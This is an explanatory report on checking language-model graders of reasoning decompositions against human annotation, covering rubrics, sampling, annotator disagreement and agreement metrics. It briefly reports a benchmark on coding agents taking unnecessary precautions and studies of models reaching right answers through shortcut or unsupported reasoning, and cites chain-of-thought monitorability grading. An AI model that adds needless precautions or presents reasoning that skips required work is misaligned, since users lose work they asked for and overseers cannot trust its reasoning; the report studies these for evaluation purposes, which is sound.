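# Checking language-model graders of reasoning decompositions against human annotation

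## What is a reasoning decomposition, and why use a model to grade it?

A reasoning decomposition is reasoning broken into parts that a reader can check one at a time. The parts may be subquestions with their answers, numbered steps, or single claims. Large language models produce more of this reasoning than any team of people could read, so developers and researchers use a grader, a language model that labels or scores each decomposition (also called a judge, an autorater or an autograder). Graders make mistakes, so people who plan to rely on one first compare its labels or scores with human labels on a small sample.

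### Three ways to break up reasoning

Could an ordinary person walk 600 km in a week? This question resembles those in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), a dataset that pairs yes-or-no questions with human-written lists of the steps needed to answer them. Answering it requires a walking speed and the hours of walking, neither of which the question mentions. The full reasoning has five steps: a person walks at about 5 km an hour; a determined walker keeps going for 10 hours a day; that makes 50 km a day; seven such days make 350 km; and 350 is less than 600, so the answer is no.

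A model can write these parts as subquestions and answer them separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The model lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers of others. It first answers the ones that don't, each in a fresh context without the original question. It then writes those answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats the process until it can answer the original question. For example, it answers "How fast does a person walk?" and "How many hours a day can a person walk?" before the question about daily distance, which depends on both answers.

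More often the parts are steps in one continuous text, each depending on the ones before. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the errors. The line breaks in the raw solutions split some of them into fragments and left others in long paragraphs, so the researchers had a language model redraw the breaks before annotation.

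The third form, a text split into claims, comes from fact-checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which one model splits each sentence into subclaims, a search tool fetches evidence for each, and a verifier labels each supported or not supported. In the paper's sentence-level tests, a passage counts as supported only if all its subclaims are supported. A good split yields claims that make sense in isolation, add nothing to the original, together cover every checkable fact in it, and match the level of detail that the verifier handles well. The level of detail varies greatly between methods. On average across six test settings, one earlier method produced about 23 subclaims, another fewer than two, and the paper's own method about eight. The verifier compares each claim with outside evidence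 and not with the other claims, so this form is better at testing whether "people walk at about 5 km an hour" is true than whether 350 follows from 50.

### Why checking the answer is not enough

Here is the walking example three times, once sound and twice flawed.

| Part | Sound | Wrong step | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 km an hour | 5 km an hour | 5 km an hour |
| Hours a day | 10 hours | 10 hours | (absent) |
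| Distance a day | 5 × 10 = 50 km | 5 × 10 = 50 km | 50 km |
| Weekly total | 7 × 50 = 350 km | 7 × 50 = **450 km** | 7 × 50 = 350 km |
| Comparison | 350 < 600, so no | 450 < 600, so no | 350 < 600, so no |

All three versions end in the right answer. In the wrong-step version, the multiplication is off by 100 km, but the total still stays under 600 km. The missing-step version contains no false number, but its 50 km a day has no support because the text never gives the hours walked each day. The answer depends on those hours. Someone who walked at 5 km an hour around the clock would cover 840 km in a week, and the answer is no only if the person walks less than about 17 hours a day.

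Real solutions show the same pattern. Experts working for Zheng and colleagues checked solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. Those solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier. Much stronger models still have the problem in another form, producing shortcut solutions that skip work the problem requires. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for shortcuts on frontier science benchmarks. After correcting for the grader's errors, it put their share for the three strongest models at about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry.

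*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, describes two ways a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. The model may fall back on memorised knowledge that happens to match the correct answer, or it may go wrong and then partly correct itself. Of the solutions with at least one step that departed from the supplied text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Memory probably explains many missing steps too. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), models could often produce the right answer with no written reasoning, which would let them jump to it from a failing derivation.

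A decomposition that contains an error can still be a good argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted 24 solutions that had a correct answer and an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or was repaired before the conclusion. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that did not affect the conclusion, like the 450 km above. Only two solutions had a real failure in the argument for the answer. The number of right-answer decompositions that count as flawed therefore depends heavily on which errors the evaluators decide to count.

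### What a grader receives and returns

That decision goes into the rubric, the written criteria and scale. The grader receives the rubric, the question, the decomposition, and sometimes a reference solution. A reference answer without the solution helps much less, because knowing that the answer is "no" doesn't reveal either flaw in the walking example.

Rubrics cover different criteria. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), sorts these into factuality (do people walk at 5 km an hour?), validity (does 7 × 50 make 450?), coherence (do earlier steps supply what this step needs?) and utility (does the step help to reach the answer?). The wrong-step version fails on validity and the missing-step version fails on coherence, so a rubric that covers only one of these two criteria will miss the other flaw.

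The simplest output a grader can give is a label. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes several sets of instructions for graders of proofs. In one, the grader must read the steps in order, check that each follows from the earlier ones, and return "incorrect" at the first serious failure. In another, it must act as an extremely sceptical professor but accept small gaps that are trivial to fill. A proof with a missing step could therefore fail under the first set and pass under the second.

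Other graders return a score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader that rates reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Reasoning with most but not all of the necessary steps gets a 3 for coverage. The missing-step version should therefore lose a point, but the wrong-step version could well keep its 4 because every part is present. Such scores may soon matter outside research. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish average legibility scores from a grader calibrated against human ratings, and notes that Google DeepMind already reports legibility in much this way.

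A grader can also return the position of an error. On the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, it gives the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if it finds none. The right output for the wrong-step version is therefore 3. *LSR-Ben* (2026) uses the same format for science and logic, but counts from 1. On both benchmarks, the grader reports only the earliest error because later steps become hard to judge. For example, it is true that 450 is less than 600, but the comparison uses a wrong total, so it is unclear whether the step counts as correct.

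A missing step has no position of its own, so Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error in the step that needs it, which in this example is the distance per day. A text split into claims has no such step to mark as wrong. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) points out that a grader can therefore confirm every claim in an incomplete answer and pass the whole answer.

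### Why not use code or people?

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code, human and model graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A short script would catch the error in 7 × 50 = 450 but could not judge whether walking 10 hours a day is reasonable. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues needed at least three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics for each solution. A model can grade free-form text at scale, though its verdicts can vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgments.

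*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that grading with a model took less than a thousandth of the time and money that grading with nonexperts did. The study compared model graders with three nonexperts on student essays and three on biology answers, taking expert scores as the truth. The best grader's average error was 3 percentage points smaller than the nonexperts' on essays and statistically indistinguishable from theirs on biology. These results are a good reason to try a model grader, but they are weaker evidence that one can be trusted on a new task. Neither task involved decompositions, the human groups were very small, and the researchers urge developers to validate graders against domain experts before use.

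### From a labelled sample to the full run

The usual procedure starts with a rubric. People use it to label a sample, and the grader labels the same items. This sample is called the calibration set. The researchers compare the two sets of labels, study the disagreements and revise the grader's instructions. Because the revisions were based on these items, the grader's good agreement with people on them is weak evidence that it will agree with people on others. The researchers therefore test the revised grader on fresh items with human labels, and if agreement is still good, they let it grade everything else.

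*Right Answer, Wrong Method* follows this pattern closely. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions blind. The researchers used 180 for development and kept 120 for the test. They turned specific disagreements on the development solutions into stricter rules for the grader. Under these rules, a solution that openly assumes the key inequality still counts as skipping required work, a response that breaks off early cannot count as clean, and citing a result does not count as deriving it.

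*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether having a model clarify the rubric could reduce the need for human labels. It used five graders on three benchmarks and kept human labels out of the revision. The clarified rubrics increased the graders' agreement with one another but not with people. Graders can evidently converge on a reading that the annotators do not share, and detecting this requires human labels.

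Shorter versions of the procedure are common, but they support weaker conclusions. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) used a grader to choose among three prompts for splitting texts into claims. The grader's scores correlated with human labels at 0.6 for the quality of the split and 0.68 for the number of missing claims, and the researchers then used it to label 6,000 instances. Correlations of that size may be enough for comparing average scores between prompts, but they leave considerable doubt about any single label. Emmons and colleagues revised their prompt on hand-made variants of one chemistry solution until the scores came out as intended. They then tested it on other solutions that they had deliberately damaged, for instance by deleting an important step, and the coverage scores fell as they should. This shows that the grader detects artificial damage, but not that it agrees with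 annotators about natural text.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for validating model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance was written for outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It also says that evaluators who refine a protocol in rounds should record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results.

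### Reading the comparison

When people and the grader both label each decomposition as sound or flawed, a four-cell table can hold the comparison. For example, people might label 80 of 100 decompositions as sound and 20 as flawed.

| | Grader passes | Grader flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label: sound** (80) | 72 | 8 false alarms |
| **Human label: flawed** (20) | 6 misses | 14 |

A false alarm is a sound item that the grader flags, and a miss is a flawed item that it passes. Sensitivity is the share of sound items that the grader passes, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of flawed items that it flags, here 14 of 20, or 0.70. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define both terms the same way in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with "correct" as the positive class. They point out that a grader with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 passes every item.

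The grader in the table agrees with people on 86 of 100 items. A strict grader that catches all 20 flaws but raises 14 false alarms would have the same agreement, and so would a lenient one that raises no false alarms but catches only 6 of the flaws. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and the usual correlation coefficients have the same problem, because swapping the counts of false alarms and misses doesn't change them. They therefore ask researchers to publish the four counts, or at least precision and recall.

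This report treats "sound" as the positive class, but many papers treat "flawed" as the positive class, so their figures need translating. *EngTrace* (2025) checks engineering solutions with a grader and an arithmetic checker. In correct answers, the two together find 0.36 of the flawed steps, with a precision of 0.70. Such papers call the 0.36 recall, but in this report's terms it is specificity, and it means that nearly two thirds of the flawed steps are missed. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 14 of 22 in the invented table. It depends on how common flaws are in the sample, so it can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone.

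The term "miss rate" can mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* defines it as the share of flawed solutions among those the grader passed. By that definition, the miss rate in the table is 6 of 78, or 8%, even though the grader passed 6 of the 20 flawed items, or 30%.

Some benchmarks also ask the grader to locate the error. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on fully correct solutions and accuracy on erroneous ones, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses it. Accuracy on fully correct solutions is the same as sensitivity, but accuracy on erroneous solutions is stricter than specificity because the grader must also name the right step. In the wrong-step version, a grader that blames the daily distance when the mistake is in the weekly total gets no credit, even though it correctly flagged the decomposition as flawed.

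## How is a human-labelled reference set built for decompositions?

Researchers first fix the labelling criteria, because annotators who check different things may label the same decomposition differently and both be right. For example, one might check each step of a calculation while another checks whether a list of subquestions is complete. Researchers then choose the items to label, the annotators and a way of dealing with disagreement.

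### What annotators look for

The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier has four criteria for individual steps: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step is factual if a reliable source backs it. The source may be the question, a supplied document or general knowledge, such as how fast people walk. If a document gives 1879 as Einstein's year of birth, a step that gives 1789 is not factual. Validity covers logic as well as arithmetic, so a step that contradicts earlier ones is invalid. The survey's example of an incoherent step adds 42 to 16 when nothing before it explains the 42.

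A step can pass one of these criteria and fail another. If someone shuffles the steps of a sound derivation, each may still be deducible from the question, but many will rely on results that appear only later. Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other criteria. They mention a collection of science explanations containing the statement that a part of a thing is present in that thing. One research team marked it as necessary to the explanation, and another as unnecessary.

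A list of subquestions or claims must also be a good split of the original. Magomere and colleagues give annotators five yes-or-no questions. Annotators judge whether each subclaim can be checked against a reliable source, keeps the meaning of the original sentence, and is clear on its own. They also judge whether the whole set captures every checkable fact and whether it avoids repeating any. For example, splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists" loses the link between the person and the year. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) train a model to verify claims by asking subquestions, and they also want each subquestion to have a single focus.

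The table applies these criteria to the question of whether someone could walk 600 km in a week.

| Criterion | Applies to | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | One part | "People walk at 15 km an hour" |
| Validity | One part, read with earlier ones | 7 × 50 = 450 |
| Coherence | One part, read with earlier ones | 50 km a day, with no hours given |
| Utility | One part, read with the question | "What shoes do walkers prefer?" |
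| One point per part | One part | "How fast and for how long can a person walk?" |
| Understandable alone | One part | "How far is that in a week?" |
| Completeness | Whole set | No subquestion about hours a day |
| No repetition | Whole set | Two subquestions about walking speed |

Completeness needs its own label, since labels on the parts don't show what is missing. Repetition can be labelled either for the whole set or for each subquestion. Magomere and colleagues give the whole set one label, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models*, mark each subquestion that repeats another. In both cases, the annotator has to see the full list.

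Researchers also need a rule for turning labels on parts into a label for the whole. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), three annotators labelled the relevance and coherence of every step in model-written solutions, and a solution passed only if all its steps did. Magomere and colleagues averaged over the subclaims of a sentence. A ten-step solution with one bad step fails under the first rule and scores 0.9 under the second. The all-or-nothing rule is closer to what people usually mean by a sound argument, but it is more sensitive to annotators' mistakes. If an annotator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, a sound 20-step solution has about a one-in-three chance of failing.

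The wording of a criterion can matter as much as the choice of criterion. When Roy Dipta and colleagues had a model rate how relevant each subquestion was to a claim, it gave almost all of them about 0.9, including tangential ones. They switched to a removal test, in which the model judges the claim with and without the subquestion's answer. A subquestion counts as necessary if removing it turns a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and as harmful if removing it does the reverse. A similar question may work better for human annotators than a relevance scale, although the researchers used the test only with a model. The test is unreliable when two subquestions duplicate each other, because removing either one changes nothing, so both look redundant even when the answer depends on having one of them.

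### How studies have labelled decompositions

Two studies from 2024 set a pattern that later work still follows, although the graders they used are now obsolete. In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) built the DepthQA dataset by having a model split 91 difficult mathematics and science questions into simpler ones, then split those again. They wanted the simpler questions to cover every concept needed for the harder one without giving away its answer. These aims conflict because spelling out every step covers more of the concepts but also reveals more of the answer. Because both judgments are subjective, the human annotators used three levels instead of two. They rated 22 of 25 top-level splits (88%) and 79 of 100 lower-level splits as fully comprehensive.

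The three annotators divided these 125 splits among themselves, so only one person labelled each split. That saved time, but it left no way to tell how much the labels depended on who gave them. Ko and colleagues report that 83.5% of the splits were comprehensive, but this is the unweighted average of the two levels' percentages. Counting every split equally gives 101 of 125, or 81%.

Zhang and colleagues' framework, SubQuestRater, used GPT-4V to grade whether subquestions about an image were relevant, free of repetition, and answerable from the image or common knowledge. People also graded the subquestions of one small model before and after fine-tuning, and their scores correlated with GPT-4V's at 0.80 to 0.87. The small model's average relevance score rose from 39 to 76 out of 100 after fine-tuning, so the check covered both poor and fairly good decompositions.

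A common design now has two annotators and a tie-breaker. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, two people rated the quality of 100 items from 1 to 5 and counted the missing claims in another 100, and a third person broke ties. The two annotators' answers correlated at 0.74 for quality and 0.58 for missing claims. The grader's correlation with the settled labels was lower than that for quality, at 0.60, but higher for missing claims, at 0.68. Labels that draw on several people contain less random error than one person's, which makes them easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't show that the grader was better than a person.

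Labelling claim quality and omissions separately revealed a trade-off that a single overall grade would have hidden. Of the three prompts the grader compared, the one with the best claims, at 4.69 out of 5, scored 0.25 on missing claims, where lower is better. The one with the worst claims, at 4.58, scored 0.06. The researchers chose the first prompt because accurate claims mattered more to them than complete coverage.

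Magomere and colleagues tested four splitting methods on 25 model responses, which gave 429 sentences to annotate. Three co-authors applied the five criteria without knowing which method had produced each split, and a majority vote decided each judgement. All three agreed more often on some criteria than on others.

| Criterion | All three agreed | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
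| No repetition | 93% | 0.9 |
| Checkable | 82% | 0.7 |
| Clear alone | 81% | 0.7 |
| Completeness | 81% | 0.5 |
| Keeps the meaning | 74% | 0.5 |

The same people produced much more consistent labels for repetition than for meaning on the same sentences. A grader that agrees with the reference on 80% of items may therefore be doing about as well as anyone can on meaning but rather poorly on repetition. The labels also showed a trade-off between completeness and avoiding repetition. One older method matched the best on completeness but scored close to zero for avoiding repetition, which suggests that it covered everything by repeating facts.

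### Which decompositions to label

A random sample shows how the grader will do on the material it is meant to grade, but it may contain few flawed items. If 5% of items are flawed, 100 random items contain about five, and 20 random items contain none in more than a third of cases. Researchers therefore often include extra flawed or difficult items, but every way of doing this changes what the comparison means.

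*LSR-Ben* balances solutions with right final answers against solutions with wrong ones. This takes little human effort, because a model can check the answers before anyone reads the reasoning. But most of the flawed solutions are then likely to have wrong answers, which can alert a grader to a problem. Flaws that can be found only by reading the steps, like those in the two flawed versions of the walking example, will be rare.

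*GRACE* uses solutions on which several model graders disagreed. Such disagreement is a reasonable sign of difficulty, and selecting for it kept the benchmark from being too easy. Graders will probably agree with people less often on this sample than on ordinary material. The sample is also least likely to include mistakes that graders share, because when all the models miss a flaw, they agree and the solution is not selected.

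Ko and colleagues took 20 answers from each of the five scores that their grader could give. This guarantees examples of high and low scores, but it distorts sensitivity and specificity unless researchers correct for it. Consider the invented grader from the previous section, which passed 78 of every 100 decompositions and flagged 22. Its sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.70. If researchers label 50 decompositions that it passed and 50 that it flagged, they should expect these counts:

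| | Grader passes (50) | Grader flags (50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 46.2 | 18.2 |
| **Flawed** | 3.8 | 31.8 |

Calculated directly from the table, sensitivity is 46.2 / 64.4, or 0.72, and specificity is 31.8 / 35.6, or 0.89, which makes a lenient grader look strict. Weighting each item by the number of decompositions it represents corrects this. With 1,000 decompositions in all, each passed item in the sample represents 15.6 and each flagged item 4.4, and applying these weights recovers the original sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70. Researchers can do this only if they recorded how they drew the sample.

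Ko and colleagues checked the decompositions of five top-level questions from each of five fields. This is a sensible way to cover every field, but mathematics supplied 54% of the top-level questions in the dataset and only 20% of those in the sample. An overall figure for the dataset should therefore weight each field by its share of the dataset's questions.

### Why 100 steps from ten chains tell less than 100 steps from 100

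Steps in one chain of reasoning share a problem, a writer and often a mistake. If a grader wrongly assumes that the walker in the example never sleeps, it may flag the hours per day, the distance per day, the weekly total and the comparison. The table of results then shows four false alarms from one misunderstanding. In a sample with one step from each of 100 chains, the same misunderstanding would affect one item.

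Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of steps per chain, and *ρ* measures how strongly the grader's successes and failures within a chain resemble each other. Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the number of unrelated steps that would be equally informative about the grader's average performance. For ten chains of ten steps:

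| Correlation within a chain (*ρ*) | Design effect | 100 steps are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Real samples vary a lot in how many labels come from each response. The 429 sentences of Magomere and colleagues come from 25 responses, about 17 from each, and the 2,044 steps in *GRACE* come from 437 solutions, fewer than five from each. If *ρ* were 0.3 in both, the 429 sentences would give as much information as about 73 independent ones, and the 2,044 steps as much as about 970. *GRACE* would therefore give about 13 times as much information with only about five times as many labels. The true correlations could be higher or lower, and researchers can estimate them from their own labels.

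Labelling every step is reasonable, since an annotator who has read a chain up to step 8 can label steps 1 to 7 with little extra effort. But when there is money for more labelling, new chains usually add more information than further steps from old ones, and new problems add more than further solutions to the same problem. A report should therefore give the number of problems and chains as well as the number of steps. Confidence intervals that treat all steps as independent will be too narrow.

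### Who does the labelling, and what they should not see

Annotators need enough expertise to find the flaws. *LSR-Ben* hired people with degrees in the relevant science, trained and tested them, and let them skip items outside their competence. *OMIBench* (2026), which contains olympiad problems with several images, required annotators to agree with an expert standard on at least 80% of a 30-item test. Such a test mainly removes clearly unsuitable candidates, because one who would agree with the experts on only 70% of items in the long run still has about a 16% chance of passing.

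The annotators are often the researchers themselves, as in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which classifies steps in the reasoning of large models. The team labelled trial batches and discussed discrepancies until they largely agreed. Researchers know the subject and the rubric, but they also share assumptions that the rubric may not state, so high agreement among them is weaker evidence that the written instructions are clear than the same agreement among outsiders would be. Researchers may also have a stake in the result. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark about unnecessary precautions taken by coding agents, two experts built and validated the tasks and two others annotated the agents' work.

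Those two annotators worked without seeing each other's decisions or the grader's. Annotators who see each other's labels may converge, which makes the rubric look clearer than it is, and annotators who see the grader's label may defer to it. Magomere and colleagues also hid which method produced each split, since one of the methods was their own. This blinding may be imperfect, because a method that produces claims like "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" is easy to recognise after a few examples.

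Some projects save time by having a model fill in the labels for people to correct. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* used this approach, as did *MM-THEBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about images, for which people spent about 120 hours checking steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro had annotated and adding missing ones. The approach suits building a large dataset better than validating a grader. If the model gets 20 of 100 labels wrong and the annotators correct 12, the other eight enter the reference set as human judgments. A grader that makes the same eight mistakes is then scored as correct on those labels, while a grader that gets them right is scored as wrong. The risk is greatest when the grader and the labelling model are closely related.

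An audit can show how many errors remain in the annotations. *MM-THEBench* re-examined 10% of its annotations and required fewer than 30% of those to be unsatisfactory. That is a loose standard for a reference set, because a grader could disagree with many of the labels and be right.

Annotators should work from the same criteria as the grader, but doing so does not guarantee that the labels measure what the researchers intend. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used a grader to record whether a model treated a mathematics problem as solvable. Two authors labelled 100 random traces using the grader's prompt, and agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.94 between the grader and each author). However, the paper defines the label as the dominant behaviour throughout the trace, while the prompt bases it on the solver's final position. A model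 that tries to solve a problem for two pages and then gives up would get different labels under these definitions. The high agreement shows that people and the grader applied the prompt in the same way, but not that the prompt matches the paper's definition.

### When annotators disagree

Researchers should measure disagreement between annotators before resolving it. Once it is resolved, all the annotators agree by construction, so agreement measured then would not show how clear the task was. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), three experts wrote guidelines for judging reasoning about code and labelled every item independently. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 on one dataset and 0.95 on another, and fewer than 5% of items needed discussion. They then settled those items together and refined the guidelines.

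A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a disagreement, and it works well against random slips. If three annotators each label 85% of items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on about 94%. Voting works less well for errors that are hard to spot but easy to confirm. If two of three annotators overlook that 7 × 50 is not 450, they outvote the one who noticed. In a discussion, that person could just point at the line. For *GRACE*, a fifth person with research experience reviewed the conflicting labels and decided after talking to both annotators. The risk of discussion is that the most senior or confident person prevails. Keeping the original labels lets others check how often that may have happened.

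Researchers can also drop the contested items. *LSR-Ben* kept only annotations on which a majority of the three annotators agreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also leaves easier items. The grader will still have to handle hard items outside the sample, so agreement on the cleaned sample is likely to be too optimistic. Researchers should at least report how many items they removed.

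How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. An annotator may have made a mistake, which they will usually admit on a second look. The rubric may be vague, in which case disagreements tend to cluster around one kind of item and become less common once the rubric covers it. Or the annotators may understand both the item and the rubric and still differ. In the missing-step version of the walking example, one annotator may not notice that the hours per day are absent, another may not know whether the rubric permits obvious omissions, and two careful annotators may disagree about whether 50 km a day is obvious.

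Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine items for which more than one label is defensible. They point out that the usual procedure adds variation by forcing raters who find two labels reasonable to pick one. They propose letting raters select every label they consider reasonable, and call the selected labels a response set. For a decomposition, the possible response sets are "sound", "flawed" and "both".

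The equation *O* = *F*(*Eθ*\*) describes the rating process. The vector *θ*\* contains the share of raters who would consistently choose each response set when working carefully. The matrix *E* accounts for slips of attention, and the matrix *F* describes how raters turn a response set into a single choice. *O* is the share of raters who choose each label, which is what most studies collect.

An invented example shows why *F* matters. Suppose that 100 annotators judge the missing-step version and make no slips. Twenty consider it sound, 20 consider it flawed, and 60 find both labels reasonable. If the 60 split evenly, the vote is 50 to 50. If all 60 choose "flawed", 80 annotators give that label, and if all 60 choose "sound", only 20 do. The majority label changes even though nobody's view of the item has changed. A grader that resolves doubt the opposite way from the annotators will appear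 wrong on this item, even though most of them would accept its answer.

When annotators split evenly between two labels, the votes alone don't show why. Everyone may find both labels acceptable, in which case either verdict from the grader is fine. Or each half may firmly believe its own label and reject the other, in which case the researchers have to decide whose standard the grader should follow.

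Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect by using five commercial models to grade the toxicity of text. In the first version of their paper, the grader they selected with the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple defensible labels. The study later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Judging toxicity involves more opinion than checking arithmetic, so the effect on labels for step validity is probably smaller. The problem could be serious for coherence, completeness and relevance, which leave more room for judgment.

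The simplest remedy is a third option that annotators must choose whenever both labels seem reasonable. Researchers can then report results separately for clear and debatable items. If they need a yes-or-no label for every item, they can set a threshold, for instance by counting an item as flawed when at least half the annotators accept that label. In the invented example, 80 of 100 annotators accept "flawed" and 80 accept "sound", so the final label depends on which of the two the threshold is applied to. Researchers should make that choice before they see the grader's results, based on whether a false alarm or a miss would do more harm.

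### Separate items for tuning and testing

Testing a grader on the items used to tune its prompt overstates how well it agrees with people. Suppose researchers try five prompts on the same 50 items, and each prompt would agree with people on 80% of all items. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best prompt will show about 87% agreement on average, by chance, and will fall back to about 80% on new items. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the overstatement but does not remove it.

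In *ParanoiaEval*, only records on which the annotators had reached consensus could serve as examples in the grader's prompt or as references for validating the grader. Any record that serves as an example should stay out of the test. All the material on one problem should also be used either to tune the prompt or to test it, but not both. If steps 1 to 5 of a solution help to tune the prompt and steps 6 to 10 test it, the test contains a problem that the researchers have already studied. Two solutions to the same problem by different models raise a similar concern.

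### How small the samples are

Human-labelled samples are usually tiny compared with the sets the grader labels. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a grader to filter automatically generated tasks for clarity and three other qualities. To check the grader, two experts scored 20 random tasks. The next table compares this sample with others described above.

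| Study | What the human labels cover | Sample | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Quality of composite tasks, 1 to 5 | 20 tasks | 2 |
| Xiros and colleagues | Whether the solver treated the problem as solvable | 100 traces | 2 |
| Ko and colleagues | Correctness of answers, 1 to 5 | 100 answers, 20 of them by everyone | 3 |
| *What and Whose Knowledge?* | Claim quality and missing claims | 100 items for each | 2 and a tie-breaker |
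| *GRACE* | Errors in each step | 2,044 steps from 437 solutions | 4 in pairs and an adjudicator |

The experts in the study by Wang and colleagues agreed closely with the grader, with weighted kappas of 0.89 and 0.88. But the filter is meant to remove any task that scores below 3 on one of the four qualities, and a random sample of 20 may contain very few such tasks. The grader could therefore agree closely with experts on the sample and still be poor at detecting bad tasks.

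The total number of items can mislead in larger samples too, because sensitivity depends only on the sound items and specificity only on the flawed ones. One dataset in *Beyond Output Correctness* has 111 items, 21 with correct reasoning and 90 with incorrect reasoning. The 90 flawed items give a fairly good estimate of the share of flawed items a grader catches. The estimate of the share of sound items it passes uses only 21 cases, so changing one label moves it by almost five percentage points.

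## Which measure of agreement shows that the grader works?

No single measure of agreement shows that a grader works. When a grader passes or flags each item, sensitivity and specificity are the most informative measures, and Youden's J combines them if researchers need one number. Cohen's kappa is most useful for comparing how well the grader agrees with people with how well people agree with one another. When a grader gives scores, researchers also need to know whether it scores higher or lower than people do.

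### Two graders and 100 steps

Suppose people label 90 of 100 steps as sound and 10 as flawed. Grader A passes every step. Grader B passes 80 of the 90 sound steps and flags 8 of the 10 flawed ones.

The agreement rate, *p*ₒ, is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items. It is 90% for A and 88% for B, so A looks slightly better even though it never finds an error. The agreement rate doesn't account for how often a grader could match the human labels without reading the steps.

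Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Researchers calculate *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. People call 90% of the steps sound and B passes 82%, so by chance both would accept 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.738 of the steps and both would reject 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018. The sum, *p*ₑ, is 0.756. B's actual agreement is 0.88, so its kappa is (0.88 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or about 0.51. A passes every step, so its *p*ₑ is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. This equals its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that kappa does not show whether the errors are false alarms or misses.

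Youden's J looks at sound and flawed items separately:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which gives a *J* of 0. B has a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.80, which gives a *J* of 0.69. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (*J* + 1) / 2, so it contains the same information. *J* doesn't depend on how common flaws are, so it doesn't show how likely a flag is to be right. Only 8 of B's 18 flags are right, despite its fairly high *J*.

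| | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grader B | 88% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

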